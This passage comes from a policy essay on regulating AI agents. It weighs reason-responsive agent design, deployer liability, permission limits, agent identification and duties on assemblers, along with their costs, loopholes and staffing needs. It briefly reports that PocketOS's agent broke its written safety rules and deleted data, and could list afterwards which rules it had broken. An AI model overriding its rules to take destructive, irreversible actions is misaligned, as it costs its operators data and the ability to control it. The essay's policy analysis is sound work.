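The second approach would build agents that treat legal rules as reasons for acting, not as penalties to weigh against a goal. Faroldi argues that law works this way for humans. It tells people what they must not do and assumes they can understand it, without anyone listing a person's foreseeable misuses. Faroldi thinks a sufficiently general agent could respond to reasons in the same way if properly designed.

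The main uncertainty is whether anyone can build it properly. PocketOS's agent worked under written safety rules and could list afterwards which ones it had broken, so being able to state the rules did not make it follow them. People break rules too, but courts can fine or imprison them, and it is unclear what would deter an agent.

Governing agents like people could also help companies avoid blame. Hacker and Holweg describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline tried to present the chatbot as a separate agent, but the tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable. Faroldi anticipates this problem and recommends studying compulsory insurance and backstop liability for developers. Faroldi also recommends an independent study of whether the AI Act's risk-management duties can work for agents now on the market.

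### What the proposals would cost

Extending rules to cover actions as well as decisions carries the greatest risk of catching harmless automation, but permission rules can catch it too. IMDA lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. If an agent sent 300 routine emails a day and a person spent 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take two and a half hours. A workable law would probably exempt routine messages, and would then miss the occasional disastrous one.

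Both of these proposals also put most of the work on deployers, and many deployers are not ready for it. Hacker and Holweg cite a Deloitte survey in which 75% of organisations intended to deploy agents by 2028, but only 21% had a mature framework for overseeing them. A law could reduce the burden by requiring suppliers to deliver agents with their most dangerous permissions switched off. The furniture retailer would then have to think carefully only about those it switched on.

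Companies could try to avoid any of these rules. Permissions are harder to disguise than a stated purpose, because an auditor can check whether an agent can delete a file. But under the assembler rule, a supplier could sell an agent with one connection missing, so that the customer who adds it becomes the assembler. A developer could move part of its research spending to another company, so the law would need to treat closely related companies as one. An operator could try to avoid identification by letting its agent log in as an employee.

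The proposals also need different kinds of regulator. Supervising ten large developers requires a few people with rare technical skills. Checking whether retailers' agents can erase company backups requires many more people, but ordinary IT auditors could do it. Regulating assemblers may be the hardest to staff, since there could be thousands of them and their products change often.

### Which proposals fit together

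Permission limits and identification support each other, because a server cannot apply an agent's limits unless it knows which agent is making the request. Duties on assemblers fit well with both, since the supplier could build in the approval step and the log, and the customer could decide what the agent may do. Company-wide regulation could cover testing and internal use before there is a customer.

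Some proposals are harder to combine. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the Texas bill's definition of "decision" too broad. Adding actions to such a law would widen it further and could spread regulators' limited expertise over millions of ordinary uses. OMB's exclusion of rule-based software also conflicts with permission rules, which depend on what a program can do, however simple it is.

Premise 4 is weak in the case of the deleted data, because a general duty to keep tested backups would be enough, although permission rules would also cover payments and other irreversible actions. The breach during a test is a better argument for a new trigger, because it involved no decision, customer or intended use that an existing rule could apply to. Even all five proposals together would do little about the adapted open-weight model if a small company published it, because the person most able to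 prevent the harm would be the one trying to cause it.
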